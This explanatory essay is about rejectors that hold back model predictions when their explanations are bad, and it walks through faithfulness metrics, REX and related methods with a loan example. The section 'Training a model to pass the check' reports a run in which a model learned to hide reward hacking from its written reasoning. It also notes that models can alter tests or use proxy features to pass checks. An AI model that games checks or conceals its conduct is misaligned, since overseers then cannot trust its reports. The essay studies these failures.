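If the explainer is at fault, deferral wrongly discards the prediction because of the explainer's error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether somebody will be arrested again use age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explainer could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. Its explanation would then be that the model predicted a man's arrest because he is black, although the model never uses his race. A rejector should stop that explanation, but the explanation is no reason to think that the prediction is wrong or that the predictor used improper grounds.

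Ghassemi and colleagues describe how failures of current explanation techniques can cause problems in decisions about individual patients, and they caution against requiring medical AI to be explainable. The bank's obvious first step is to run SHAP again with more samples or try another explainer, which costs far less than an analyst's review. The best argument for deferral is that the bank often cannot tell which component is at fault and still has to answer the applicant, so handing the case to an analyst is the cautious choice until it can tell.

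An unreliable explainer also casts doubt on the decisions the rejector accepts. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports the view of Babic and colleagues that rationales for opaque predictions give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand. An explanation that ranks income and debts as the most important factors may be just as inaccurate as one that ranks the weekday first. Stradiotti and colleagues hope that accepted decisions will rest on validated reasoning, but this requires the explanations to be faithful. The later version of their method therefore also gives the rejector measurements of faithfulness and stability.

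Rudin's own remedy is to stop using separate explainers.

1. An explainer cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model.
2. If a tenth of its explanations are wrong and nobody knows which tenth, nobody can trust any of them.
3. For data with meaningful features, models that people can read directly are often about as accurate.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

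COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict re-arrest, requires more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences are equally accurate. If the bank used a simple scorecard, its staff would see the points for the weekday before anyone applied. They could delete those points and retest the scorecard once, so the bank would not have to reject Saturday applications one by one.

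A rejector is meant to get round the second premise by finding the bad tenth of explanations. If it found them reliably, people could trust the rest. But Stradiotti and colleagues used a linear predictor in their benchmark tests, which gives each feature a fixed weight that an auditor can read, so Rudin's remedy was largely available already. That remedy is harder to apply to images, where Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define. Readable models can also give unacceptable reasons in unusual cases. For example, a bank using a scorecard that rewards years in the same job might turn down somebody who has just moved to a better one. The bank might want a person to review that case even though the explanation is perfectly faithful.

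### The person who takes over

The last objection is that the person may decide worse than the predictor. Suppose the predictor would misjudge 10 of 100 badly explained applicants and the analyst would misjudge 15. If the bank defers all 100 to the analyst, it gets human reasons for every decision but makes five more mistakes. Some of those mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, so they harm applicants as well as the bank.

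A human's reasons may be no better either. People often find a justification after they have made up their minds, and an experienced doctor may not be able to say what made one patient look sicker than another. Buijsman replies that others can still examine and dispute the reasons a person gives, even if they don't perfectly describe how the person decided. That is an advantage over a nonsensical list only if the bank requires the analyst to write reasons down, because an applicant gets no explanation if the analyst just ticks "refuse".

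### A credit refusal, a scan and a film

The table applies the three claims to three decisions that seem right but have bad explanations.

| | Is it evidence of error? | Does it wrong the person? | Does it hinder oversight? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credit refusal** | Yes, if the predictor used the weekday | Yes | A little | Try to correct the explanation, then defer |
| **Scan reading** | Yes, if the predictor used something other than anatomy | Less than a wrong diagnosis would | Only if nobody else reads the scan | Usually a warning |
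| **Film recommendation** | Perhaps, but errors are cheap | No | No | Drop the explanation |

The credit refusal is the best case for deferral. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement for this purpose and points out that US law requires lenders to give their principal reasons for adverse decisions. The bank should first rerun the explainer and check how much changing the weekday affects the prediction. If the day makes little difference, the applicant needs a corrected explanation. If it makes a large difference, or the bank cannot tell, an analyst should decide. An applicant approved with the same explanation would have much less to complain about, so a bank concerned with what it owes applicants could set a stricter threshold for refusals than for approvals. The definition Stradiotti and colleagues use has a single threshold for both.

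Suppose a predictor detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray with a confidence of 0.95, but the heat map offered as its explanation highlights a metal marker at the edge of the image. The map may be uninformative. Rudin shows maps for "dog" and "musical instrument" on the same photograph that look almost identical, because such maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. The hospital can cover the marker and run the predictor again. If it no longer detects pneumonia, the hospital should suspend the predictor for all patients.

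Until somebody has done that test, withholding the finding could delay treatment for a patient who has pneumonia. A radiologist can look at the lungs herself, so she is better off with the finding and a warning about the map. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with AI systems that surpass them. This also counts against hiding a finding from a radiologist who is less accurate than the system. Deferral is more attractive when the predictor calls a scan normal and no radiologist would otherwise see it, because a mistake could go unnoticed for months.

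A film service might recommend a thriller that a subscriber will enjoy, but explain the choice by saying that she once watched a programme about bread. The explanation is silly and may even be a sign that the next recommendation will be poor. But she can judge the film from its trailer, and at worst she loses an evening. Vredenburgh's right to explanation does not apply to decisions with such low stakes, and nobody would pay a person to choose the film instead. The service can remove the explanation and keep the recommendation.

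## Defining and measuring a bad explanation

A loan officer can see at once that the weekday is a bad reason for refusing credit, but a bank that wants to automate her judgment needs a definition of a bad explanation. The later version of the method by Stradiotti and colleagues tests whether an explanation is faithful, stable and plausible. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what drove the prediction. Stability is how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs repeatedly on the same prediction. A computer can measure both by running the predictor and the explainer again. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person considers good reasons, so measuring it requires some record of human judgment.

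### Faithfulness

Suppose that the predictor really does rely on the weekday, and that the bank has set its explainer to report only two features and give the others a score of zero. To measure *sufficiency*, the bank keeps the two reported features fixed, alters the others many times, and averages the change in the predicted chance of repayment. If the explanation names everything that matters, the prediction should barely move. To measure *necessity*, the bank alters the reported features and keeps the others fixed, and the prediction should move a lot. With *a* as the average change from altering the unreported features and *b* as the average change from altering the reported ones, the formulas are:

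- sufficiency = e^(−*a*)
- necessity = 1 − e^(−*b*)
- faithfulness = 2 × sufficiency × necessity ÷ (sufficiency + necessity)

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. The table applies it to two possible explanations of the same refusal, with invented values for *a* and *b*.

| Reported features | *a* | *b* | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
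| Weekday and income | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Income and debt | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The explanation that names the weekday scores nearly twice as high on faithfulness as the one that gives a respectable reason, because the predictor did use the weekday. Faithfulness scores can detect misreported reasons, but not bad reasons that the explainer reports accurately.

Bolla and colleagues removed one cited concept at a time, so two clues that pointed to the same answer could mask each other. Altering all the reported features together prevents this, unless the explainer reported only one of the clues. But the formula uses only whether each score is zero. Faithfulness would be the same if the explainer gave the weekday −0.15 and income −0.45 instead of the reverse, or if it got the signs wrong and reported that a low income had helped the applicant.

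Even a perfect explanation of a yes-or-no prediction cannot score above about 0.77 for faithfulness, because a probability can change by at most 1, which limits necessity to 0.63. Most scores will be well below that, and they depend on how easily the prediction changes. Suppose two explanations each name exactly the features that matter, so both have a sufficiency of 1. If altering those features changes one prediction by 0.5 on average and the other by 0.1, their faithfulness scores are 0.56 and 0.17. The second explanation is just as accurate as the first, but a bank that rejected the lowest-scoring explanations would probably reject it.

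### Stability

Researchers also use "stability" for how little an explanation changes when the case or the training data changes slightly. Stradiotti and colleagues measure only the variation between runs of the explainer. They generate ten more explanations of the same prediction and average each one's Pearson correlation with the original. A correlation of 1 means that the scores in the two explanations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

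The table compares the loan applicant's original scores with two invented reruns.

| | Weekday | Income | Debt | Years in job | Correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.12 | +0.02 | |
| Rerun A | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.03 | 0.98 |
| Rerun B | −0.15 | −0.42 | −0.14 | +0.01 | 0.24 |

If eight of the ten reruns look like A and two look like B, the stability of the original explanation is (8 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.24) ÷ 10, or 0.83.

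People can abuse instability by choosing whichever explanation suits them. A lender could rerun the explainer until it produced something like rerun B, then tell the applicant that her income was the main problem. A bank that reruns SHAP to repair a bad explanation should therefore decide on the number of samples in advance and accept the result. High stability does not prove accuracy, because an explainer that misrepresents the predictor in the same way every time has a stability of 1.

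Stradiotti and colleagues also describe a measure of complexity, which is low when a few features account for most of the explanation. They leave it out of their tests because they already limit the number of non-zero scores. It would also be a poor guide in the loan example. An explanation that mentioned only the weekday would have a complexity of 0, the best possible result, while the applicant's original list has 1.02 and four equal scores would give 1.39.

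### Plausibility

To test their method cheaply, Stradiotti and colleagues replaced the human judge with a list of features for each of five datasets. Each list names features that a good explanation should use, features that it should not use, or both. An explanation is correct on a listed feature if it gives a non-zero score to a feature it should use, or a score of zero to a feature it should not use. Plausibility is the share of listed features on which the explanation is correct, ignoring unlisted features, and the explanation passes if this share is above one half.

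For the breast cancer data, seven relevant features, including the stage of the cancer, came from clinical guidelines, and one irrelevant feature was added. An explanation that uses four of the seven and gives zero to the irrelevant one scores 5/8 and passes. If it also uses the irrelevant feature, it scores 4/8 and fails, because a passing score must be above one half.

| Dataset | Prediction | Features to use | Features not to use | Needed to pass |
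|---|---|---|---|---|
| iknl | Whether a breast cancer patient needs surgery | 7 | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| sleepstage | Whether a person is asleep | 4 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| celeba | Gender, from attributes of a face | 0 | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| adult | Whether a person has a high income | 0 | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| compas | Whether a person will reoffend | 0 | 2 | 2 of 2 |

In the income data, the forbidden features are sex, race and native country. An explanation that uses race but not sex or native country scores two thirds and passes. In the reoffending data, where only sex and race are forbidden, an explanation that uses race but not sex scores one half and fails. A longer list of forbidden features can therefore make the test more lenient. With nine forbidden features, an explanation could use four and still pass.

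This arithmetic assumes that each attribute occupies a single column of the data. Software often splits an attribute like race into one column per category, which would change the count. Stradiotti and colleagues describe how they prepared the two medical datasets but not the income data. They list 12 features for the income data, far too few for a column per country, so the assumption is probably right. With separate columns, the test could be even weaker, because an explanation could use every column for race and sex and still pass by giving zero to about forty countries.

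The other two tests would not flag this explanation. If the predictor relies on race and the explainer reports that accurately every time, the explanation is faithful and stable, so it receives the label "high-quality". A rejector trained on such labels will learn to accept it. The loan explanation could also pass if the bank listed only protected attributes, since the weekday would not be on the list.

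The lists were only a substitute for experts, and a loan officer who saw race among the reasons for a refusal would presumably object. But a bank using a list in practice should reject any explanation that includes even one forbidden attribute. It should also set a minimum size for the score, so that a race score of 0.001 does not count as much as one of 0.45.

### The pass rule

In these tests, an explanation counts as high-quality only if it passes on faithfulness, stability and plausibility. The least faithful 10 per cent of explanations fail on faithfulness, and the same cutoff applies to stability. Stradiotti and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 5 and 20 per cent.

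Of 1,000 explanations, 100 fail on faithfulness and 100 on stability, so the machine measures remove between 100 and 200, depending on how many explanations fail both. In the income data, 27 per cent of explanations, or 270 in 1,000, were labelled low-quality, so between 70 and 170 failed on plausibility alone. In the sleep data, 60 per cent were labelled low-quality, and most of these, 400 to 500 in 1,000, failed only on plausibility, because they did not use enough of the four listed features.

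A cut-off at the worst 10 per cent also grades explanations relative to one another, so a tenth of the bank's explanations will fail on stability however good or bad its explainer is. That is acceptable in an experiment that compares rejectors on the same data, but a bank deciding what to send to applicants needs a minimum standard. For stability, it could require an average correlation of, say, 0.9. A fixed standard for faithfulness is harder to choose, because the score depends partly on how easily the prediction changes.

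### Learning the measure from human ratings

PASTA, which Kazmierczak and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the list of features with a model of human opinion. People rated explanations for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and objectivity, and the designers trained a scoring model on the ratings. A large pretrained network converts each explanation into numbers, and a simple linear layer predicts from them how people would rate it. The model can then score explanations that nobody has rated.

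PASTA is meant for images and for use across many datasets, so it has ratings for only 25 explanations per dataset. Stradiotti and colleagues want a rejector for one task and use many more ratings for that task, including those from a study of soccer predictions. A general score would suit a bank with no ratings of its own, but loan officers and radiologists accept different reasons, so a score trained on opinions about one kind of explanation may not work for the other.

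A human rating of faithfulness also measures something different from the formula, which requires running the predictor on altered cases. A person looking at a highlighted photograph can judge whether the highlighted part looks like a sensible basis for the answer, which is closer to plausibility. For a rejector, such a rating is a useful addition to the machine measures but a poor substitute for them.

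### Explanations that language models write

When a language model explains its answer in sentences, there are no relevance scores to compare with zero. Another test of faithfulness is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If the explanation for a refused loan is the applicant's debts, a reader should expect the model to approve a similar applicant who has none.

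*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models acted as observers. They saw the question and answer and predicted what the model would answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. For most of the data, the similar case was a real record that differed in one or two features.

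The authors measure the share of the observers' errors that the explanations remove:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 per cent of their original errors. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across models. Explanations helped less when a different model wrote them, even a stronger one that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers contain some information about its criteria that an outsider cannot work out from those answers.

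*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that explanations helped, but emphasised how much the result depends on the test. Hong and Roth used older models, such as GPT-4, and altered general knowledge questions in several ways, for example by changing "all birds" to "some birds", replacing a key word, or adding a relevant fact. People and language models then tried to predict the models' answers to the altered questions. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model acting as judge and about 15 for a stronger one, and the most helpful type of alteration differed between the two.

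The stronger judge had less to gain from explanations because it could already predict more answers without them. On questions with an added fact, it was right 63 per cent of the time without an explanation, compared with about 40 per cent for the weaker judge. Scores could fall below 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions because the judges could decline to guess. Part of the gain may therefore come from judges being more willing to answer after reading an explanation, whether or not they understood the model better. A bank could not use either study's figures to predict results for its own loan officers.

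A rejector also cannot use an average gain to identify which explanations are bad. Mayne and colleagues come closer by labelling an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. Such explanations made up about 6 per cent of those from Gemini 3 Flash, 8 per cent from GPT-5.2 and 15 per cent from the smallest Qwen 3 model. A bank could adapt the method by changing a feature or two of each application, asking several observer models to predict the new decision, and rejecting the case if they all get it wrong. This would take several extra model calls per application, and it would miss any false explanation that the chosen changes did not expose.

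On the income questions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education as when they did not, and about 1.25 times as likely when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. A list of forbidden attributes would therefore have been little help in finding these explanations, which mostly misdescribed how the models used ordinary, relevant facts.

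An explanation can have a high gain even when the reasons it gives are bad. For example, if a model refused everybody who applied on a Saturday and its explanation included that rule, observers could predict those refusals perfectly.

### Sound reasons that people reject, and false ones they accept

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided. GPT-5.2 produced an example in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The model had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first answer would probably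 rate the explanation highly, because the principle is familiar and fits the choice.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what makes people trust an explanation. It studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, before settling on a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and gave carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The other correctly gave nitrogen with 87 per cent confidence, and the team kept its own answer, nitrogen.

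Gor and colleagues report that people's trust depended on surface similarity and on whether an explanation contained quotations, whereas coherent reasoning and the system's understanding of the question predicted whether the answer was correct. Players abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question, which suggests that quotations can help. But quotations were not assigned at random, and competition participants had built the AI systems in different ways, so systems that quoted clues may also have differed in other respects. A rejector trained on these players' trust could still learn to accept an explanation because it contains a quotation, even if the quotation does not support the answer.

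People can also reject a sound reason, as the doctor may have done with the size of the skin lesion. Suppose the bank's records show that applicants with no debts default more often than applicants with small debts, because many debt-free applicants have never had to repay a loan. The predictor slightly lowers the chances of debt-free applicants, and the explainer reports this accurately. A loan officer who sees debt as a bad sign marks the score as a mistake. If her colleagues agree, the rejector will hold back these predictions, even though the reason is faithful, stable and supported by the data.

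Requiring explanations to pass all three tests does not help in this case, because an explanation that fails on plausibility fails overall. The requirement also gives only partial protection against plausible but false explanations. Suppose the predictor uses the weekday for every applicant, but in 30 per cent of cases the explainer lists income and debt instead. Only the least faithful 10 per cent of all explanations can fail on faithfulness, so at least two thirds of the false ones will pass that test, and they will also look plausible.

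The bank can check a disputed reason against its records. If officers often object to how the predictor scores having no debts, the bank can compare repayment rates for applicants with and without debts. If the records support the predictor, the officers need to see that evidence before they rate more explanations. Agreement among the officers would not prove the reason wrong, because they may all share the same mistaken belief.

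### Training a model to pass the check

The tests so far assume that the predictor has not been trained on their results. If developers do use the results for training, the predictor may learn to pass without improving its reasons.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this seems to have happened. The problem was reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. A coding model might, for example, alter the tests its program must pass. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions.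 The share of hacking cases in which the model did not mention the hacking rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking less. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison supports Google's view that the pressure caused the model's silence about hacking, but it covers only two runs and does not show how large the effect would be in another model.

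In REX, the predictor is already trained when the rejector starts to judge its explanations, so it is not under this kind of pressure. But Stradiotti and colleagues plan to train the two together and to use the rejector's ratings to correct models that have learned the wrong patterns. Relevance scores would be harder to fake than sentences, because a separate explainer calculates them from the predictor's behaviour, but the predictor could still adapt. If training penalised any use of race, the predictor could rely on postcodes that carry much of the same information, and its explanations would then score better against a list that forbids only race.

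A milder version can arise without training. If the bank tries twenty combinations of predictor and explainer and keeps the one with the fewest rejected explanations, it may select one that is good at producing acceptable lists. To guard against this, the bank could keep some tests out of both training and selection. For example, an auditor could alter the weekday and the postcode on a sample of past applications and check whether the predictions change more than the explanations imply.

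## Building a rejector that judges explanations

A bank can calculate faithfulness and stability automatically, but it can't have a loan officer rate every explanation, because that would take her almost as long as deciding the cases herself. REX learns from a limited number of ratings to predict how people would judge the rest. Stradiotti and colleagues train it after the predictor and the explainer are finished, so a bank could add it to a system it already uses.

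### The training data

The bank first collects a sample of explanations and turns each one into a row of numbers. The row holds the relevance score of every feature, the faithfulness and stability of the explanation, and a label of 1 for a good explanation or 0 for a bad one. With five features, each row has seven inputs and one label.

In the simulated tests, the label depends partly on the cutoffs for faithfulness and stability. REX receives both measurements as inputs, so a bank could program the cutoffs directly. It is harder to capture how people judge the list of scores, which REX has to learn from examples.

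Using the machine measures as inputs also makes REX slower, because measuring stability alone requires running the explainer eleven times per application instead of once.

The row leaves out the applicant's details and the prediction. This could matter because a score of −0.15 for income is reasonable for an applicant who earns $21,000 but strange for one who earns $210,000, and REX cannot tell the two apart. Versions of REX that also received the details did no better in the tests, probably because there were too few labels to learn which scores suit which applicants.

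People can also flag individual scores that they think are wrong. In their user study, Stradiotti and colleagues asked participants to rate on a five-point scale how well each explanation matched the one they would have given, and then to identify any features the system had used incorrectly. They labelled an explanation bad if its average rating was below 3, and a feature wrong if most raters flagged it. The flags are optional, since REX can learn from the labels alone, but they take little extra effort to collect because someone rating an explanation is already looking for scores that seem wrong.

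### Making more examples from each rating

Ratings are expensive, so REX makes 5, 10 or 20 altered copies of each rated explanation and gives every copy the same label as the original. The flags determine which scores it may alter:

- in a good explanation, REX adds random noise only to the scores that people flagged as wrong;
- in a bad explanation, it adds noise only to the scores that people did not flag.

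If people accept an explanation despite a small error, they should still accept it when the error is slightly different. If they reject an explanation because of some of its scores, changing the other scores should not make it good, because the scores they objected to are still there.

For each score that may change, the calculation is:

new score = old score + ε₀ × σ × random draw

Here σ is the standard deviation of that feature's scores across all rated explanations, so features whose scores vary more receive more noise. The random draw comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer chooses ε₀, the overall noise level.

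Suppose the bank adds the number of missed payments to its form, so its predictor now has five features. An officer rates two explanations of refusals. She calls the first bad and flags the weekday. She calls the second good but also flags the small score it gives the weekday. The table shows two copies of each explanation with ε₀ set to 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weekday | Income | Debt | Years in job | Missed payments | Label |
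|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 | |
| ε₀ × σ | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | |
| **Bad explanation** | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Copy 1 | −0.40 | −0.11 | −0.16 | +0.03 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | −0.40 | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| **Good explanation** | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 1 |
| Copy 1 | +0.02 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 1 |
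| Copy 2 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 1 |

In the bad explanation, the weekday keeps its score of −0.40 because if noise moved it to −0.05, the officer might accept the copy, and the label of 0 would be wrong. Copies of this explanation teach the classifier that a weekday score of −0.40 makes an explanation bad across a range of scores for income and debt. In the good explanation, the scores for income and debt stay fixed because changing them could make the explanation bad.

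The published formula uses standard deviations where a normal distribution takes variances. Read literally, it would give the income noise a standard deviation of 0.22, more than twice the spread of income itself. The table uses ε₀ × σ, on the assumption that the authors meant this.

The labels of the copies are guesses, and too much noise can make them wrong. The highest setting that Stradiotti and colleagues try is an ε₀ of 1. At that level, about one in eleven copies of the good explanation would give the weekday a score below −0.20, and REX would still learn to accept them. The simulated tests can't reveal this problem because plausibility in them depends only on whether a score is zero. Noise corrects a wrongly omitted feature by making its score non-zero, while a forbidden feature's score stays non-zero. An explanation that passes without noise still passes with it, however large the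 noise.

Missing flags also cause problems. If the officer finds nothing wrong with a good explanation, REX may change nothing, which makes all the copies identical to the original. If she calls an explanation bad without flagging any score, REX adds noise to every score, including the one she objected to.

### The classifier

REX trains a support vector machine on the enlarged set of rows. This classifier looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the good and bad examples. It scores a new explanation by which side of the boundary the explanation falls on and how far away it is. REX then compares that score with the threshold τ. Any other classifier that produces a score would also work.

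The boundary can be straight or curved, which matters for features that should have no influence. An officer would object equally to a weekday score of −0.45 or +0.45. A curved boundary can reject both and accept the scores in between, while a straight one can reject only the high scores or only the low ones.

Stradiotti and colleagues try all 81 combinations of three types of boundary, three penalties for misclassified examples, three numbers of copies and three noise levels. They set aside a tenth of the rated explanations and keep the combination that works best on them.

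### How ULER differed

ULER, the first version, used the same augmentation and type of classifier, but its only inputs were the relevance scores. It took less computation to run because it did not need the machine measures. Its labels recorded only whether a person found the explanation good, so a false explanation that listed income and debt would count as good if the loan officers liked it.

Stradiotti and colleagues also simulated the labels differently, using a second model instead of a list of features to stand in for the expert. This model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it for the same task and explained its predictions too. They labeled the predictor's explanation of a case bad if its correlation with the random forest's explanation of that case was below 0.25.

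To simulate the flags, they measured how far each score was from the random forest's score. In a bad explanation, they flagged the features with the largest differences, which made up 75 per cent of the total difference. In a good one, the flagged features made up only 25 per cent.

The table applies this to the first loan applicant, with invented scores for the random forest.

| | Weekday | Income | Debt | Years in job |
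|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.22 | +0.07 |
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The correlation is −0.07, so the explanation is bad. The differences add up to 0.85. The weekday and income account for 0.70 of that, so both get a flag. An officer would probably have flagged only the weekday, because a low income is a fair reason for a refusal even if the score is smaller than she would expect.

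These labels measure whether two models agree, so the explanation would have passed if the random forest had also relied on the weekday. The feature lists in the later version are crude, but they at least specify which reasons are acceptable.

### SceneRejector

Other designs use explanations to predict errors. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*, Chen (2022) built a rejector called SceneRejector for software that recognises the type of room in a photograph. The rejector works in three steps.

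1. Chen draws up a list of objects that the classifier should use for each type of room. Crowd workers rate the relevance of objects on a scale from 1 to 20, and Chen adds objects that are common in one type of room and rare in others. Generic items such as walls come off the list.
2. A heat map shows which parts of the photograph most influenced the classifier. An object detector then names the objects in those parts.
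3. A decision tree receives a record of which listed objects the classifier used, and decides whether to accept the prediction.

The lists contain some odd entries. The one for bedrooms consists of "bed", "lampshade", "couple", "cats", "banner" and "post". Chen checked the final lists alone and acknowledges that this may have introduced personal bias.

SceneRejector examines the classifier's reasons, as REX does, but learns from a different label. Its decision tree is trained to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. Chen admits that this rule is faulty, because some predictions are correct for the wrong reasons. If the classifier recognises a kitchen but the heat map highlights only a chair, Chen thinks the rejector should reject the prediction, but the training label is "accept". Chen proposes asking crowd workers to check the labels against the heat maps, which would bring SceneRejector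 much closer to REX.

The loan application that was correctly refused because of the weekday would be labelled "accept" under Chen's rule. A rejector trained on such labels would learn to reject predictions based on the weekday only if the weekday appeared more often in the explanations of wrong predictions than in those of right ones. SceneRejector is therefore an error-based rejector that uses explanations as evidence.

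Chen also trained the rejector on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, 225 of each, which could make it too strict in practice. In the earlier example with 1,000 predictions, bad explanations were more common among the wrong predictions, but about 86 per cent of the badly explained predictions were still correct. In a balanced sample, most badly explained predictions would be wrong, so the decision tree would learn to reject them all.

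The main aim was to catch confident errors, which a confidence threshold misses. The classifier came from earlier research that had deliberately biased the training photographs. For example, the researchers removed photographs containing people for every type of room except kindergarten classrooms, so the classifier learned to associate people with kindergartens. SceneRejector rejected many errors with a confidence above 0.8. But in the eight cases that Chen presents in detail, between 14 and 46 per cent of the predictions it rejected were correct.

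Chen compared the designs using a measure of value that penalizes wrong predictions. A confidence threshold alone was best in five of the eight cases, and a threshold combined with SceneRejector was best in the other three. Chen attributes these results to good calibration, meaning the classifier's confidence matched how often it was right. If so, SceneRejector helps mainly when confidence is poorly calibrated and a threshold lets many errors through.

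The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Across 13 classifiers, the correlation between calibration error and SceneRejector's advantage over a confidence threshold was 0.41. With so few classifiers, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance.

The experiment was also a weak test because it had few of the badly calibrated classifiers for which a feature-based rejector might be most useful. Chen split the task into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a room is a bedroom. If the classifier mistook a kitchen for a kindergarten classroom, its answer to the bedroom question still counted as correct, because neither room is a bedroom. This hid many of the planted errors and reduced the calibration error from nearly 0.4 to mostly below 0.1.

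### L2loRe

A counterfactual is a similar case that the predictor would decide differently. For example, the bank might have approved a refused applicant if she had earned $2,000 more. *L2loRe*, a short 2024 paper by Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, uses the distance to the nearest counterfactual as a measure of confidence. If a small change would reverse the decision, the system rejects the case and gives a written reason. If the applicant would need to double her income to be approved, the nearest counterfactual is much further away, so the system would issue the refusal.

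This is ambiguity rejection with a more readable measure of confidence. L2loRe doesn't check whether the change that would reverse the decision is sensible. If the bank would have approved the same application on a Tuesday, the counterfactual may be close enough for L2loRe to reject the case. But it would treat an applicant who narrowly missed the required income the same way, although income is a good reason for the decision. The written reason could still be useful, because an analyst who reads that a different weekday would have changed the decision knows what to investigate.

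The preliminary results cover six datasets with 200 test cases each. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, accuracy rose from 72 per cent for all cases to 83 per cent for the accepted ones, but the system rejected nearly 60 per cent of the cases, leaving 81. On a German credit dataset, accuracy rose from 73.5 to 80 per cent while the system rejected 34 per cent of the cases. Punzi and colleagues do not compare these results with an ordinary confidence threshold, which would normally raise accuracy as well.

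Any such method also depends on how it measures distance. The thresholds that Punzi and colleagues selected ranged from 0 to more than 3,700. The highest was for the credit data, probably because credit records contain sums of money. If a system doesn't rescale its features, a difference of $1,000 in income counts a thousand times as much as one extra missed payment.

### Asking a person about part of the explanation

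REX passes the whole case to a person even if only one part of the explanation is doubtful. A concept bottleneck model makes a narrower question possible because it first predicts a set of concepts that people can understand, and then decides from those concepts alone. A bank's model might predict whether an applicant has a stable income, heavy debts and a reliable payment history, and use only these three answers to decide on the loan.

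*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) adds a "defer" option to every concept and to the final decision. If the model defers on a concept, a person supplies the answer and the model continues with it. The analyst might only have to say whether the applicant's income is stable.

The model learns when to ask by trying to minimise a total loss. For every concept and for the final decision, the loss is:

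- 0 if the model answers correctly, and 1 if it answers wrongly;
- λ if the model defers and the person is right, and λ + 1 if the person is wrong.

Here λ is the penalty for consulting a person. The best policy is to consult the person when the model's chance of error is greater than λ plus the person's. If λ is 0.10 and the analyst misjudges whether an income is stable 5 per cent of the time, the best policy is to consult her on that question when the model's chance of error is above 15 per cent. This applies learning to defer separately to each part of the decision.

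No practical method can minimise this loss directly, so Pugnana and colleagues train with a smoother substitute. They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original loss if the parts of the model that predict different concepts share no adjustable parameters. They also train the concept stage separately from the decision stage. When developers train both together, the concept scores can carry hidden information. For example, the score for "stable income" might also record the weekday without an analyst knowing.

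One test used small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The model had 16 concepts, too few to distinguish a deer from a cat. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers, including those people gave, when there was no penalty for asking a person.

| Model | What it could defer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Concepts and final answer | 98.4% |
| Opaque model | Final answer | 94.7% |
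| Concept bottleneck | Final answer only | 91.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | Concepts only | 90.7% |

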